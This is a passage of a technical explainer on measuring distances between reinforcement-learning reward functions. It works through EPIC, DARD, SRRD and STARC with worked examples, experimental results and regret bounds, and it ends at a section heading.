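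Shaping cancels regardless of the distributions used for the random draws, but the choice of distributions still matters if the reward contains errors. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error in one transition affects the correction more when the draws are more likely to include that transition. On the grid, with equal weight on nine cells and five actions, an error of 1 in a single transition changes the correction by at most 0.025. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the draws widely. But random pairs of states include jumps no agent could make, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these jumps because its training data contained none.

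### Measuring how far apart two canonical forms are

The second step uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so R and 100R are at distance 0, while 0.001R and −0.001R are at distance 1. Subtracting the rewards instead makes the first pair look far apart and the second pair look close.

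The correlation depends on the coverage distribution, which sets the weight of each transition. For the grid, Gleave and colleagues weighted every combination of cell and action equally. If the agent stays put when it walks into a wall, each cell is the destination of 5 of the 45 combinations, so all nine values of Path and Cliff count equally. Path has a mean of 0, and its squared deviations sum to 20. Cliff has a mean of −2/3, and its squared deviations sum to 46. The products of the two rewards' deviations in each cell sum to 26. The correlation is therefore 26/√(20 × 46) ≈ 0.857, which gives a distance of 0.27.

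In the heated room, the coverage distribution can determine the result. When all eleven temperatures count equally, the distance reward and the near-miss reward have a correlation of −0.08. This gives an EPIC distance of 0.73, slightly more than for two uncorrelated rewards. If the data instead come from a room that a good controller already keeps between 19 °C and 21 °C, the distance reward is −1, 0 and −1 at 19, 20 and 21 °C, and the near-miss reward is −2, 0 and −2. The EPIC distance is then 0, because the near-miss reward is exactly twice the distance reward.

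EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between two rewards is the same in both directions, can be zero even when they are not identical, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The triangle inequality helps when the true reward is hard to obtain, for example because people have to supply it. Researchers can collect enough of it to build a stand-in within, say, 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

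Often there is no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters, where several methods produced similar rewards. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods share training data or produce the same errors. Gleave later acknowledged that, without a true reward, EPIC cannot be used to determine whether any of the learned rewards is correct.

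### How a small distance limits regret

A distance between rewards is useful only if a small value means that the resulting policies are also good. Suppose R_A is the true reward and an agent follows a policy that is optimal for R_B. For finitely many states and actions, the theorem of Gleave and colleagues is

regret under R_A ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the true reward (the square root of its average square).

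The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the agents will do. For every transition, K times the coverage probability must be at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition at any given time step. For example, if an agent is certain to make some transition at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of one in a thousand, then K is at least 1,000.

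The proof first bounds how much a policy's return can change when one reward replaces the other. At each step, the expected difference between the rewards is at most K times their average difference over the coverage distribution, and adding up the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The regret involves two such changes, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the average difference into the Pearson distance gives another factor of 2. Going back from the canonical reward to the original gives a factor of 4, because canonicalising can make a reward up to four times as large, and multiplying these three factors gives 16.

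If K stays bounded, the theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an untested environment. At ordinary distances, however, the bound can be too loose to be useful. On the grid, with all 405 combinations of cell, action and next cell equally likely, K can be as high as 405. Path has a typical size of 1.49, so at a distance of 0.27 the theorem limits regret to about 258,000. Since the rewards lie between −1 and 4, regret can't exceed 500 anyway, so the bound is informative only at distances below about 0.0005.

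There is no matching lower bound on regret. In an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, every policy has the same expected return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

Gleave restated the theorem with the extra condition that the coverage distribution must equal the distribution of transitions used for canonicalising. The Path and Cliff calculation satisfies this condition, but the maze experiments below do not. *A general framework for reward function distances* reports that EPIC has "serious pathologies in some settings".

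### Two rival measures, tested on a line

Gleave and colleagues devised two other measures for comparison. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) computes the return of each complete run under both rewards, then takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. It is simple and fast but mishandles shaping when runs start in different places.

If there is only one starting state, shaping shifts the return of every long run equally, so it doesn't change the correlation between returns. Now suppose there are two starting states, and we shape both rewards with the same potential, huge at one starting state and zero at the other. The returns then mostly reflect where each run began, so they are almost perfectly correlated and the distance is close to 0, however different the original rewards were. If we give the two rewards opposite potentials, the distance approaches 1. *Towards Improving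 Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that in tasks that never end, potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences between distributions of runs only if the distributions have the same mix of starting states.

The other measure, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), finds the reward equivalent to R_A that is closest to R_B, using a distance based on subtraction. It then divides that distance by the distance from R_B to the nearest reward equivalent to zero, so that the scale of R_B doesn't matter. In theory, shaping doesn't affect NPEC, but outside small tables it needs a neural network to search for the best potential, and the search can fail to find it. Its value can also change when the two rewards are swapped.

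The researchers tried all three measures on PointMass, in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. A sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and a dense version adds shaping based on the change in the agent's distance from the origin. Each comes with and without a penalty for acceleration, and the sparse and dense versions are equivalent when both include the penalty or both omit it. A fifth reward is minus the distance from the origin.

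The distance between equivalent rewards should be 0. EPIC gave both equivalent pairs a distance of at most 0.001. ERC gave one of these pairs a distance of 0.56, because runs in this task have random starting points. NPEC gave the same pair 0.58 when the rewards were compared in one order and 0.22 in the other.

The appendix lists how long each method took to make 25 comparisons on PointMass, and the width of its least certain 95% confidence interval:

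| Method | Running time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, coarse estimate | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full estimate | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies on the five rewards, three times each | 4 hours 6 minutes | |

The main text instead gives 31 hours for NPEC. By either figure, NPEC took longer than training the policies, the step these measures were meant to avoid.

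ERC did better than EPIC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for every pairing of a running reward with a backflip reward, as if the two were unrelated. ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. All the rewards in that task had similar shaping, so ERC's sensitivity to shaping did little harm. Gleave and colleagues advise against relying on ERC alone.

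### Four learned rewards in a maze

PointMaze is a harder test, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on artificial data generated from the true reward. The first learned directly from reward values (regression), and the second from comparisons between short pieces of runs. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model to distinguish an expert's behaviour from that of a second agent, the generator, while the generator learns to imitate the expert. One AIRL reward depended on the state alone and the other on state and action.

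The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using transitions from three sources: an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored those policies by the true reward. The EPIC distances below are multiplied by 1,000, and returns closer to zero are better.

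| Reward used for training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

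The two rewards close to the true reward produced good policies, and the two distant ones produced bad policies. This was also true in the maze with the moved wall, even though all the distances were computed in the original maze. A policy trained in the original maze would have run into the new wall, so testing the old policies would not have shown which rewards would work in the changed maze, as comparing the rewards did.

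EPIC also ranked the four learned rewards in the same order for each source of transitions, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two across sources. NPEC was far less stable. With transitions from random behaviour, it placed the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward was, but only twice as far with transitions from the expert.

In the second maze, policies trained on the comparison reward scored better on the true reward than policies trained on the true reward itself, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparison reward can't be more accurate than the true reward, so the gap must come from how well the training went. This weakness of the rollout method led Gleave and colleagues to compare rewards directly.

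The AIRL generators did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained on the final rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable for the transitions the generator made but not for the different ones an untrained agent tries.

The table covers only four learned rewards, which fall into two widely separated groups, so it provides little evidence about whether EPIC can choose between two rewards of similar quality. But the researchers also measured the rewards at many points during training, and found that distance and regret fell together. Gleave notes that all the tests used artificial data on simulated control tasks. Rewards learned from real people would probably be further from the true reward, and the methods might rank differently.

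### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to defeat their own measure. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent's starting point, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. An agent acting at random seldom reaches that spot, and the expert is even less likely to go there because the spot is not on or near the best route to the goal.

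With transitions from random behaviour, Mirage had a distance of 17.0 (again multiplied by 1,000), closer to the true reward than any of the four learned rewards. With transitions from the expert, its distance was 0.05, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the second, about as bad as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. With mixed transitions, the distance rose to 397, close to the 404 of the state-only AIRL reward, whose policies also failed. The mixed transitions reached the false goal because the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall and the random actions then led it off the route.

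The same thing can happen in the heated room. Suppose a faulty reward equals −|T − 20| everywhere except at 15 °C, where it is 5 instead of −5. As with the swapped thermometer, the best policy under this reward cools the room to 15 °C and has a regret of 46.1. If the coverage distribution includes 15 °C once in every 10,000 transitions and divides the rest equally among the other ten temperatures, the EPIC distance is only 0.033, about the same as for the regression reward in the maze, which produced good policies. If all eleven temperatures are equally common, the distance is 0.66.

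The regret theorem still holds in this example, but K is at least 10,000 because the optimal policy for the faulty reward spends almost all its time in a state that the coverage distribution almost never includes. A small distance is reassuring only if K is also small, and K depends on where the agent goes after training on the reward being checked.

With random transitions, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage was wide enough to suggest a coverage problem. It ran from 3.49 to 35.2, compared with 35.5 to 36.1 for the regression reward, probably because only some samples included a few transitions near the false goal. But with expert transitions, the whole interval for Mirage was below 0.1, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the coverage is adequate.

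In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues give the rule of thumb that narrow coverage makes rewards look too similar and broad coverage makes them look too different. Mirage fits the first half of this rule, but other results in the paper's appendix do not. When the researchers confined a random agent to a small square that excluded the goal, Mirage's distance fell to 0.03, but the regression reward's distance rose to 705. Narrow coverage can therefore also make a good reward look bad, probably because the true reward varies so little within the square that small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation.

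Coverage can also be too broad. When the researchers drew states and next states independently, most transitions were jumps the agent could never make. The regression reward's distance rose to 398, while Mirage's was 0.06. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which the mixture of random and expert behaviour provided in this maze. The mixture would also have missed a false goal that neither policy came near.

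"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" points out that any test that treats a reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can only detect errors on the transitions it visits. But training an agent also searches for high rewards, and in this case the agent's poor returns exposed the problem with Mirage that sampling random transitions had missed. The paper recommends reporting EPIC distances alongside the results of trained policies.

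## Impossible and missing transitions in simulators and sparse data

The random pairs of states in EPIC's canonical form include many moves that the agent can never make. In the heated room, where the temperature changes by at most one degree per step, 90 of the 121 pairs of temperatures are two or more degrees apart. EPIC includes them because it is meant to work for any dynamics.

A formula such as −|T − 20| gives a sensible score even to a jump from 15 °C to 25 °C, but a neural network trained on recorded transitions may not. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's score for this transition is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, and EPIC includes it in the canonical value of every ordinary transition that starts or ends where the teleport starts.

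### Averages that follow the dynamics

The paper's authors, Wulfe and colleagues, propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

A is again a random action, but S′ is a state reached by taking A in s, and S″ is a state reached by taking A in s′. DARD needs a transition model to find these states, which can be a simulator or a network that predicts the next state. It then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms, as EPIC does.

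For a move from 18 °C to 19 °C, the corrections average over these moves:

| Correction | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|
| For the state the move enters | 19 °C to any temperature | 19 °C to 18, 19 or 20 °C |
| For the state the move leaves | 18 °C to any temperature | 18 °C to 17, 18 or 19 °C |
| Last term | Any temperature to any temperature | 17, 18 or 19 °C to 18, 19 or 20 °C |

DARD's corrections for the two states follow the dynamics, but its last term does not fully follow them, because it includes jumps from 17 °C to 19 °C or 20 °C and from 18 °C to 20 °C. DARD needs these jumps to remove potential shaping. The other two corrections leave behind the average potentials of S′ and S″, and the last term cancels both only if it goes from the same S′ to the same S″. No jump in the last term is longer than three degrees, whereas EPIC includes jumps of ten.

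### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. The researchers trained one reward network by regression on a shaped version of the true reward, and another on comparisons between trajectory segments. They also wrote a reward by hand that equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. They trained a second regression network on shuffled data, pairing states with actions and next states at random, so that it was trained on the kind of transitions EPIC uses to compare rewards.

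These are the distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and measured on transitions from random behaviour, with the true return of a policy trained on each reward:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
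| Regression, shuffled data | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the ordinary regression reward produced a good policy, but its EPIC distance of 690 is close to the 707 expected for unrelated rewards. Correlating the raw rewards, without trying to remove shaping, gave 642, so EPIC's correction made the result worse. The network trained on shuffled data had a distance of only 14.4, which confirms that the problem comes from unfamiliar transitions. Shuffling isn't a general solution, because it requires the correct reward for transitions that never happen. The researchers could compute this from their formula for the true reward, but people labelling a real robot's behaviour have no such formula.

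In Reacher, EPIC placed the comparison reward closer to the true reward than it placed the regression reward, although the policy trained on the comparison reward scored far worse. EPIC's two distances differ by 17, with standard errors of 3.9 and 10.8, which is weak evidence that it would consistently misrank the rewards and better evidence that it could not distinguish them. DARD ranked them correctly, with standard errors of about 2, but its distances of 49.7 for regression and 63.5 for comparison barely reflect the gap between the policies' scores of 82.3 and 32.8.

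Some of the design choices favoured DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers chose network inputs that would make the networks fail on impossible moves. These inputs included squared distances between positions before and after the move, which are always small in real data but become huge when a ball teleports. In Reacher, they lengthened the time step and added a reward for reaching the goal so that neighbouring moves would have clearly different rewards.

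A broader test in Reacher used 128 reward functions with randomly chosen weights for distance, effort and reaching the goal. Reward functions with a small DARD distance to the true reward generally produced policies with high returns. The exceptions included some that were close to the true reward but gave almost no reward until the arm reached the goal. Insufficient training probably explains these cases, since earlier experiments had shown that such policies improve with more training.

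### Smooth rewards and faulty models

DARD compares each move only with its neighbours, so it needs neighbouring moves to have different rewards. In the heated room, the reward depends only on the next temperature, so two of the corrections cancel, leaving the reward for the temperature the room reaches minus the average reward for the temperatures it could have reached. At 17 °C this difference is 1 for heating, 0 for holding and −1 for cooling.

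Suppose a learned reward has independent errors of about 0.1 at each temperature. Away from 20 °C and the ends of the range, its DARD distance from the true reward is about 0.05. If the controller acts ten times as often and each action changes the temperature by only 0.1 °C, the canonical values shrink to 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The errors are now as large as the differences between actions, and the DARD distance rises to about 0.38. The EPIC distance is about 0.03 in both cases, because EPIC compares temperatures across the whole range.

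Wulfe and colleagues found the same effect in the point maze from the EPIC experiments. With random behaviour, a regression reward had a DARD distance of 195 (multiplied by 1,000) and an EPIC distance of 14.8. When they made each time step five times as long, the distances fell to 16.3 and 6.34. Part of the first gap may reflect a real fault in the regression reward, since a policy trained on it scored −8.02 in the original maze, compared with −4.73 for one trained on the true reward.

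The maze also suits EPIC because its true reward depends only on the current state and action. Networks trained on that reward tend to ignore the next state, so an impossible next state has little effect. EPIC's good results there don't show how well it will handle rewards that depend on the next state. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DARD as "more predictive and accurate" than EPIC, which matches the results on Bouncing Balls and Reacher but not on this maze.

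DARD also depends on its transition model. In Bouncing Balls, replacing the hand-written model with a learned one barely changed the regression reward's distance, from 28.4 to 29.0. In Reacher, the same change lowered the distance from 184 to 143 on transitions from an expert. The expert keeps the arm near the target, where a tiny movement determines whether it earns the reward for reaching the goal. The learned model exaggerated these movements, which put the arm clearly outside the target area. Rewards are easier to predict there, so the regression reward looked more accurate than it was.

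A learned model can also miss rare events; in a driving simulator, it might never predict a collision. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then have a DARD distance of zero, unless the recorded data contain a collision, which DARD would score directly. Conversely, a model that predicts impossible moves can make equivalent rewards look different. But if two rewards differ only by potential shaping on every conceivable move, even a completely wrong model gives a distance of zero, because the shaping cancels whatever the model predicts.

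### Two rewards that agree on every possible move

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD on theoretical grounds. Unlike EPIC's correction, DARD's is not potential shaping, because its last term depends on s and s′ together in a way that no potential can reproduce. DARD's canonical form may therefore rank policies differently from the original reward. Applying the formula twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret, so two rewards may have a small DARD distance but a very large regret.

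Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible moves can still affect DARD. In their example, state 1 always leads to state 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, whichever of two actions the agent takes. Two reward functions are both zero on all these moves. On impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other swaps these numbers. The agent always earns zero under both reward functions, so they are equivalent in this environment. Yet with γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

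Twelve of those 18 combinations are impossible, so the comparison includes moves that wouldn't appear in a recorded dataset. On the possible moves alone, both canonical forms are zero everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. The example therefore doesn't show whether DARD would give wrong results on real data.

In the heated room, DARD can assign a nonzero distance to two equivalent rewards. A copy of the distance reward that adds 10 points to any jump of two degrees or more is equivalent to the original, because the controller can't make such a jump. But DARD's last term averages over nine pairs of temperatures. Three of those pairs are such jumps when the move heats or cools the room, and two are when it holds the temperature, so the copy's canonical value is 3 lower for heating and cooling and 2 lower for holding. Between 17 °C and 19 °C, with all three actions equally common, the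 DARD distance on possible moves alone is 0.26. The error would be smaller with a network whose scores for short jumps are roughly right, which is what Wulfe and colleagues found in their experiments.

### Moves that nobody recorded

So far we have assumed a reward function that can score any move, even if badly. Sometimes we only have a log of moves and their rewards, and a move missing from the log has no reward value. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such logs can be very sparse. A 10×10 grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell makes fewer than 400 different moves, however long it runs. Short logs leave out many of those too.

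The usual EPIC estimator adds up the available rewards and divides by the number a complete log would contain, so a missing reward counts as zero. Suppose a state has a potential of 20 and half of the transitions out of it are missing. Shaping lowers the reward for leaving that state by 20, and the correction should add 20 back, but it adds only 10.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and one action. Every move has a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials between −20 and 20, and γ is 0.5. Without the shaping, the canonical value of any move is 0. They computed the canonical value of one move 1,000 times, with different potentials each time. With a complete log, it was always 0. With 33% of the moves missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36, several times the unshaped reward. The average stayed near 0, but that doesn't help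 much when comparing two particular rewards.

### Extra terms to cancel the shaping

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), builds its averages from moves that are likely to be in the log. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The six groups of states are:

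| Group | States in it |
|---|---|
| S₁ | States that follow s′ |
| S₂ | States that follow s, except those where a run ends |
| S₃ | All states where a recorded move starts |
| S₄ | All states where a recorded move ends |
| S₅ | States that follow those in S₁ |
| S₆ | States that follow those in S₂ |

The terms with S₁ and S₂ are local averages like DARD's, and the term from S₃ to S₄ is an average over the whole log, like EPIC's. These three terms leave the average potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄. Each of the four remaining terms cancels the potential of the group where it starts but introduces the potential of the group where it ends. The potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so no potentials remain. If every state can follow every other and the log is complete, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all give the same canonical form.

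The terms from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ are the weak points because they pair states from different parts of the log, and many of those transitions will be missing. Some should be present, though, because S₁ is part of S₄, so the transitions from S₁ to S₅ are among those from S₄ to S₅. Similarly, S₂ is part of S₃, so the transitions from S₂ to S₆ are among those from S₃ to S₆.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a theorem about how much shaping can remain when transitions are missing. It applies to two rewards that differ only by shaping and have the same transitions in their logs, and it assumes that hardly any transitions are missing from the averages that follow the dynamics. This assumption is plausible when the log is sparse because most transitions are impossible. It is much less plausible when the log is sparse because the recording was short, which is half of the problem SRRD is meant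 to solve.

If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the theorem limits the relative error to M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. The proof limits the leftover shaping to 2M for all three, then divides by the largest value the canonical reward could take, which is 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD. SRRD's limit is lowest only because its canonical reward has more terms. A sum of six terms can be much smaller than its maximum, and Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may not follow this order in practice. The case for SRRD therefore rests mainly on experiments.

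### Comparing thin logs

For the main test, they generated pairs of equivalent rewards on a 20×20 grid and in a simplified version of Bouncing Balls, with shaping terms up to five times as large as the reward itself. They recorded between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random agent under each reward and measured the distance between the two rewards, which should have been zero. When the agent occasionally jumped to a random state, all three measures improved with longer recordings, and SRRD approached zero fastest. When the agent could only move to neighbouring states, the recordings always covered less than 10% of all combinations. EPIC then did barely better than correlating the raw rewards, and SRRD did best by a wide margin.

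SRRD can still be far from the true distance. In another test, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two shaped versions of a reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on a 15×15 grid. The true distance is again zero. SRRD gave values from 0.56 to 0.64, depending on which agent recorded the data, and about 0.58 when the log contained every possible move. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Unrelated rewards would be at 0.71, so a reader who saw only these numbers would conclude the two versions had little in common.

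Another way to handle the gaps is to divide by the number of rewards found instead of the number expected. This made all three measures more accurate on sparse data, and SRRD remained the most accurate. Predicting the missing rewards by regression helped when the reward was a simple polynomial of the agent's position and action, but made the results worse when the reward was random or followed a sine curve. Regression also brings back the original problem of trusting a learned reward on unobserved moves.

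### Recognising agents by their rewards

A distance between rewards can be useful even if its absolute values are inaccurate, as long as it puts similar rewards closer together than dissimilar ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by identifying agents from their rewards. They recorded many sets of runs from agents with different habits and obtained a reward for each set, either from a hand-written rule or from one of three inverse reinforcement learning methods. For each reward in a test set, they found the most similar rewards in a training set and guessed the agent that appeared most often among them.

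They did this in seven domains, including video games, recordings of robot manipulation and hospital records. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the four sources of rewards:

| Domain | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
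| StarCraft II | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robot manipulation | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Hospital records | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source. Its lead was statistically significant over raw correlation in all 28, over EPIC in 22 and over DARD in 24. The largest gain was in drone combat with one of the learned rewards, where SRRD was right 78.3% of the time and DARD, the next best, 65.1%.

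Most of the gains are only a few points. The researchers added random shaping to some of the hand-written rewards, which is what SRRD is built to remove. SRRD's lead was smaller with most of the learned rewards. In the hospital data, the "agents" are five groups of patients with different illnesses, and one group has 187 of the 409 patients. Always guessing that group would be right 46% of the time, so 60.9% accuracy is a modest improvement.

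All three measures also assume that the unwanted differences between rewards are potential shaping. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, none of the measures did better than raw correlation. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With batches of 100 recorded moves and 100 state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward values, while DARD and SRRD each need about a million.

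### When impossible moves become possible

In Bouncing Balls and Reacher, the reward with noise on impossible transitions had a DARD distance of 0 in both environments and EPIC distances of 642 and 529, respectively. If the dynamics stay the same, the DARD distance is right, and the policies trained on that reward did well. But if the dynamics changed so that the agent could make some of those transitions, it would be pursuing noise, and the high EPIC distances reasonably reflect that risk.

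The same is true of the copy of the distance reward that adds 10 points for jumps of two degrees or more. With the old heater, the ideal distance between the two rewards is zero. Suppose the owner installs a stronger heater that adds two degrees per step, while cooling still removes one. Under the original reward, the best policy is to bring the room to 20 °C and hold it there, which earns 0 per step. Under the copy, the controller can heat the room from 19 °C to 21 °C, cool it back to 19 °C in two steps and repeat this indefinitely, earning 8 points per cycle.

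Newer methods that avoid canonical forms involve the same choice. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) checks a learned reward by comparing how it ranks whole runs with how the true reward ranks them, because training policies in its environments requires too many resources. This check never requires a score for an impossible move, but it can't reveal errors on moves missing from the runs. The paper recommends the measure only for a large and diverse set of runs.

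The choice therefore depends on where the reward will be used. Wulfe and colleagues suggest DARD for checking a reward that a company regularly retrains on new data. If the new version is close to one that has already worked well, it is probably safe to continue. Otherwise, somebody should inspect the differences. This makes sense for a robot that stays in the same kind of building with the same motors. If the designer knows how the environment will change, Skalse and colleagues recommend using the new dynamics in the comparison instead of the old ones. For the stronger heater, that means scoring two-degree jumps, but a network trained only on the old heater's data has no examples of them to learn from.

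## Random environments: tying the distance between rewards to regret

A small EPIC distance limits regret, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean that regret will be high. DARD was published without a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when optimising the wrong reward can cause little regret. Their solution, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances, because its definition leaves several choices open. They tested many members of the family in randomly generated environments.

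### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

In a given environment, potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling never change how a reward ranks policies, so a distance between rewards should ignore all three. To compare two rewards, STARC puts each in a canonical form that removes shaping and redistribution, divides it by its norm to remove scale, and then measures the distance between the results.

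The most practical canonical form is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It requires a fixed policy π, which can be any policy at all. If V(s) is the expected return from state s under π, then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is a next state drawn with its real probability after action a in state s. The result is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers V by Φ in every state.

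In the heated room, let π be the policy that always holds. With γ = 0.9, holding at temperature T forever has a return of −10|T − 20| under the distance reward. The canonical value of heating from 18 °C is therefore −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 10, while holding has a value of 0 and cooling −10. For any reward that depends only on the temperature after the move, the canonical value is ten times the change in reward from the old temperature to the new one. Under the near-miss reward, heating from 18 °C has a canonical value of −10, because the reward is 1 lower at 19 °C than at 18 °C.

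The numbers depend on π, and Skalse and colleagues stress that every reward in a comparison must use the same π. If each reward used its own optimal policy, the formula would produce Baroncini and colleagues' normal form, which requires solving the task first.

The next step divides each canonical reward by a norm, a measure of its size. This can be the sum of the absolute values (L₁), the square root of the sum of squares (L₂), the largest absolute value (L∞), or the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays unchanged. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, again with a choice of norms. Skalse and Abate's standard choice is half the L₂ distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

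Over the 33 combinations of temperature and action, the squared canonical values add up to 2,000 for both the distance reward and the near-miss reward, and the products of the two rewards' values add up to 400. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 400/2,000 = 0.2, and half the L₂ distance is √((1 − 0.2)/2) = 0.63. Adding 10 points to the distance reward for jumps of two degrees or more produces a copy at distance 0 from the original, because VAL never uses the score of an impossible jump. DARD gave a distance of 0.26 between the copy and the original.

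### Rewards as directions

A geometric picture explains why this works. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted by powers of γ. The policy's expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. A policy is then a point in space, a reward is an arrow, and the return depends on how far the point lies along the arrow. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

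This polytope has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A reward for the heated room consists of 11 × 3 × 11 = 363 numbers, one for each combination of temperature, action and next temperature. Redistribution accounts for 330 of these dimensions and shaping for another 11. Changing a reward along any of these 341 dimensions adds the same amount to every policy's return. The polytope has the remaining 22 dimensions, and a canonical form keeps only the part of the reward that affects differences in return between policies.

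If an agent makes a single choice among three outcomes, its policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope of policies is a triangle. In the earlier example, one reward gives the outcomes 0, 4 and 10 points and another gives them 0, 6 and 10. Subtracting each reward's average puts both arrows in the plane of the triangle, where they are 13° apart, so the distance between the rewards is 0.11.

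Both rewards rank the same outcome highest, but they value the middle outcome differently. Under the second reward, the middle outcome is worth as much as a 60% chance of 10 points. An agent that swaps this gamble for the middle outcome loses nothing under the second reward but loses 2 of a possible 10 points under the first. This is the largest loss from any swap that doesn't lower the second reward, and it grows as the angle between the arrows widens.

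### Bounds in both directions

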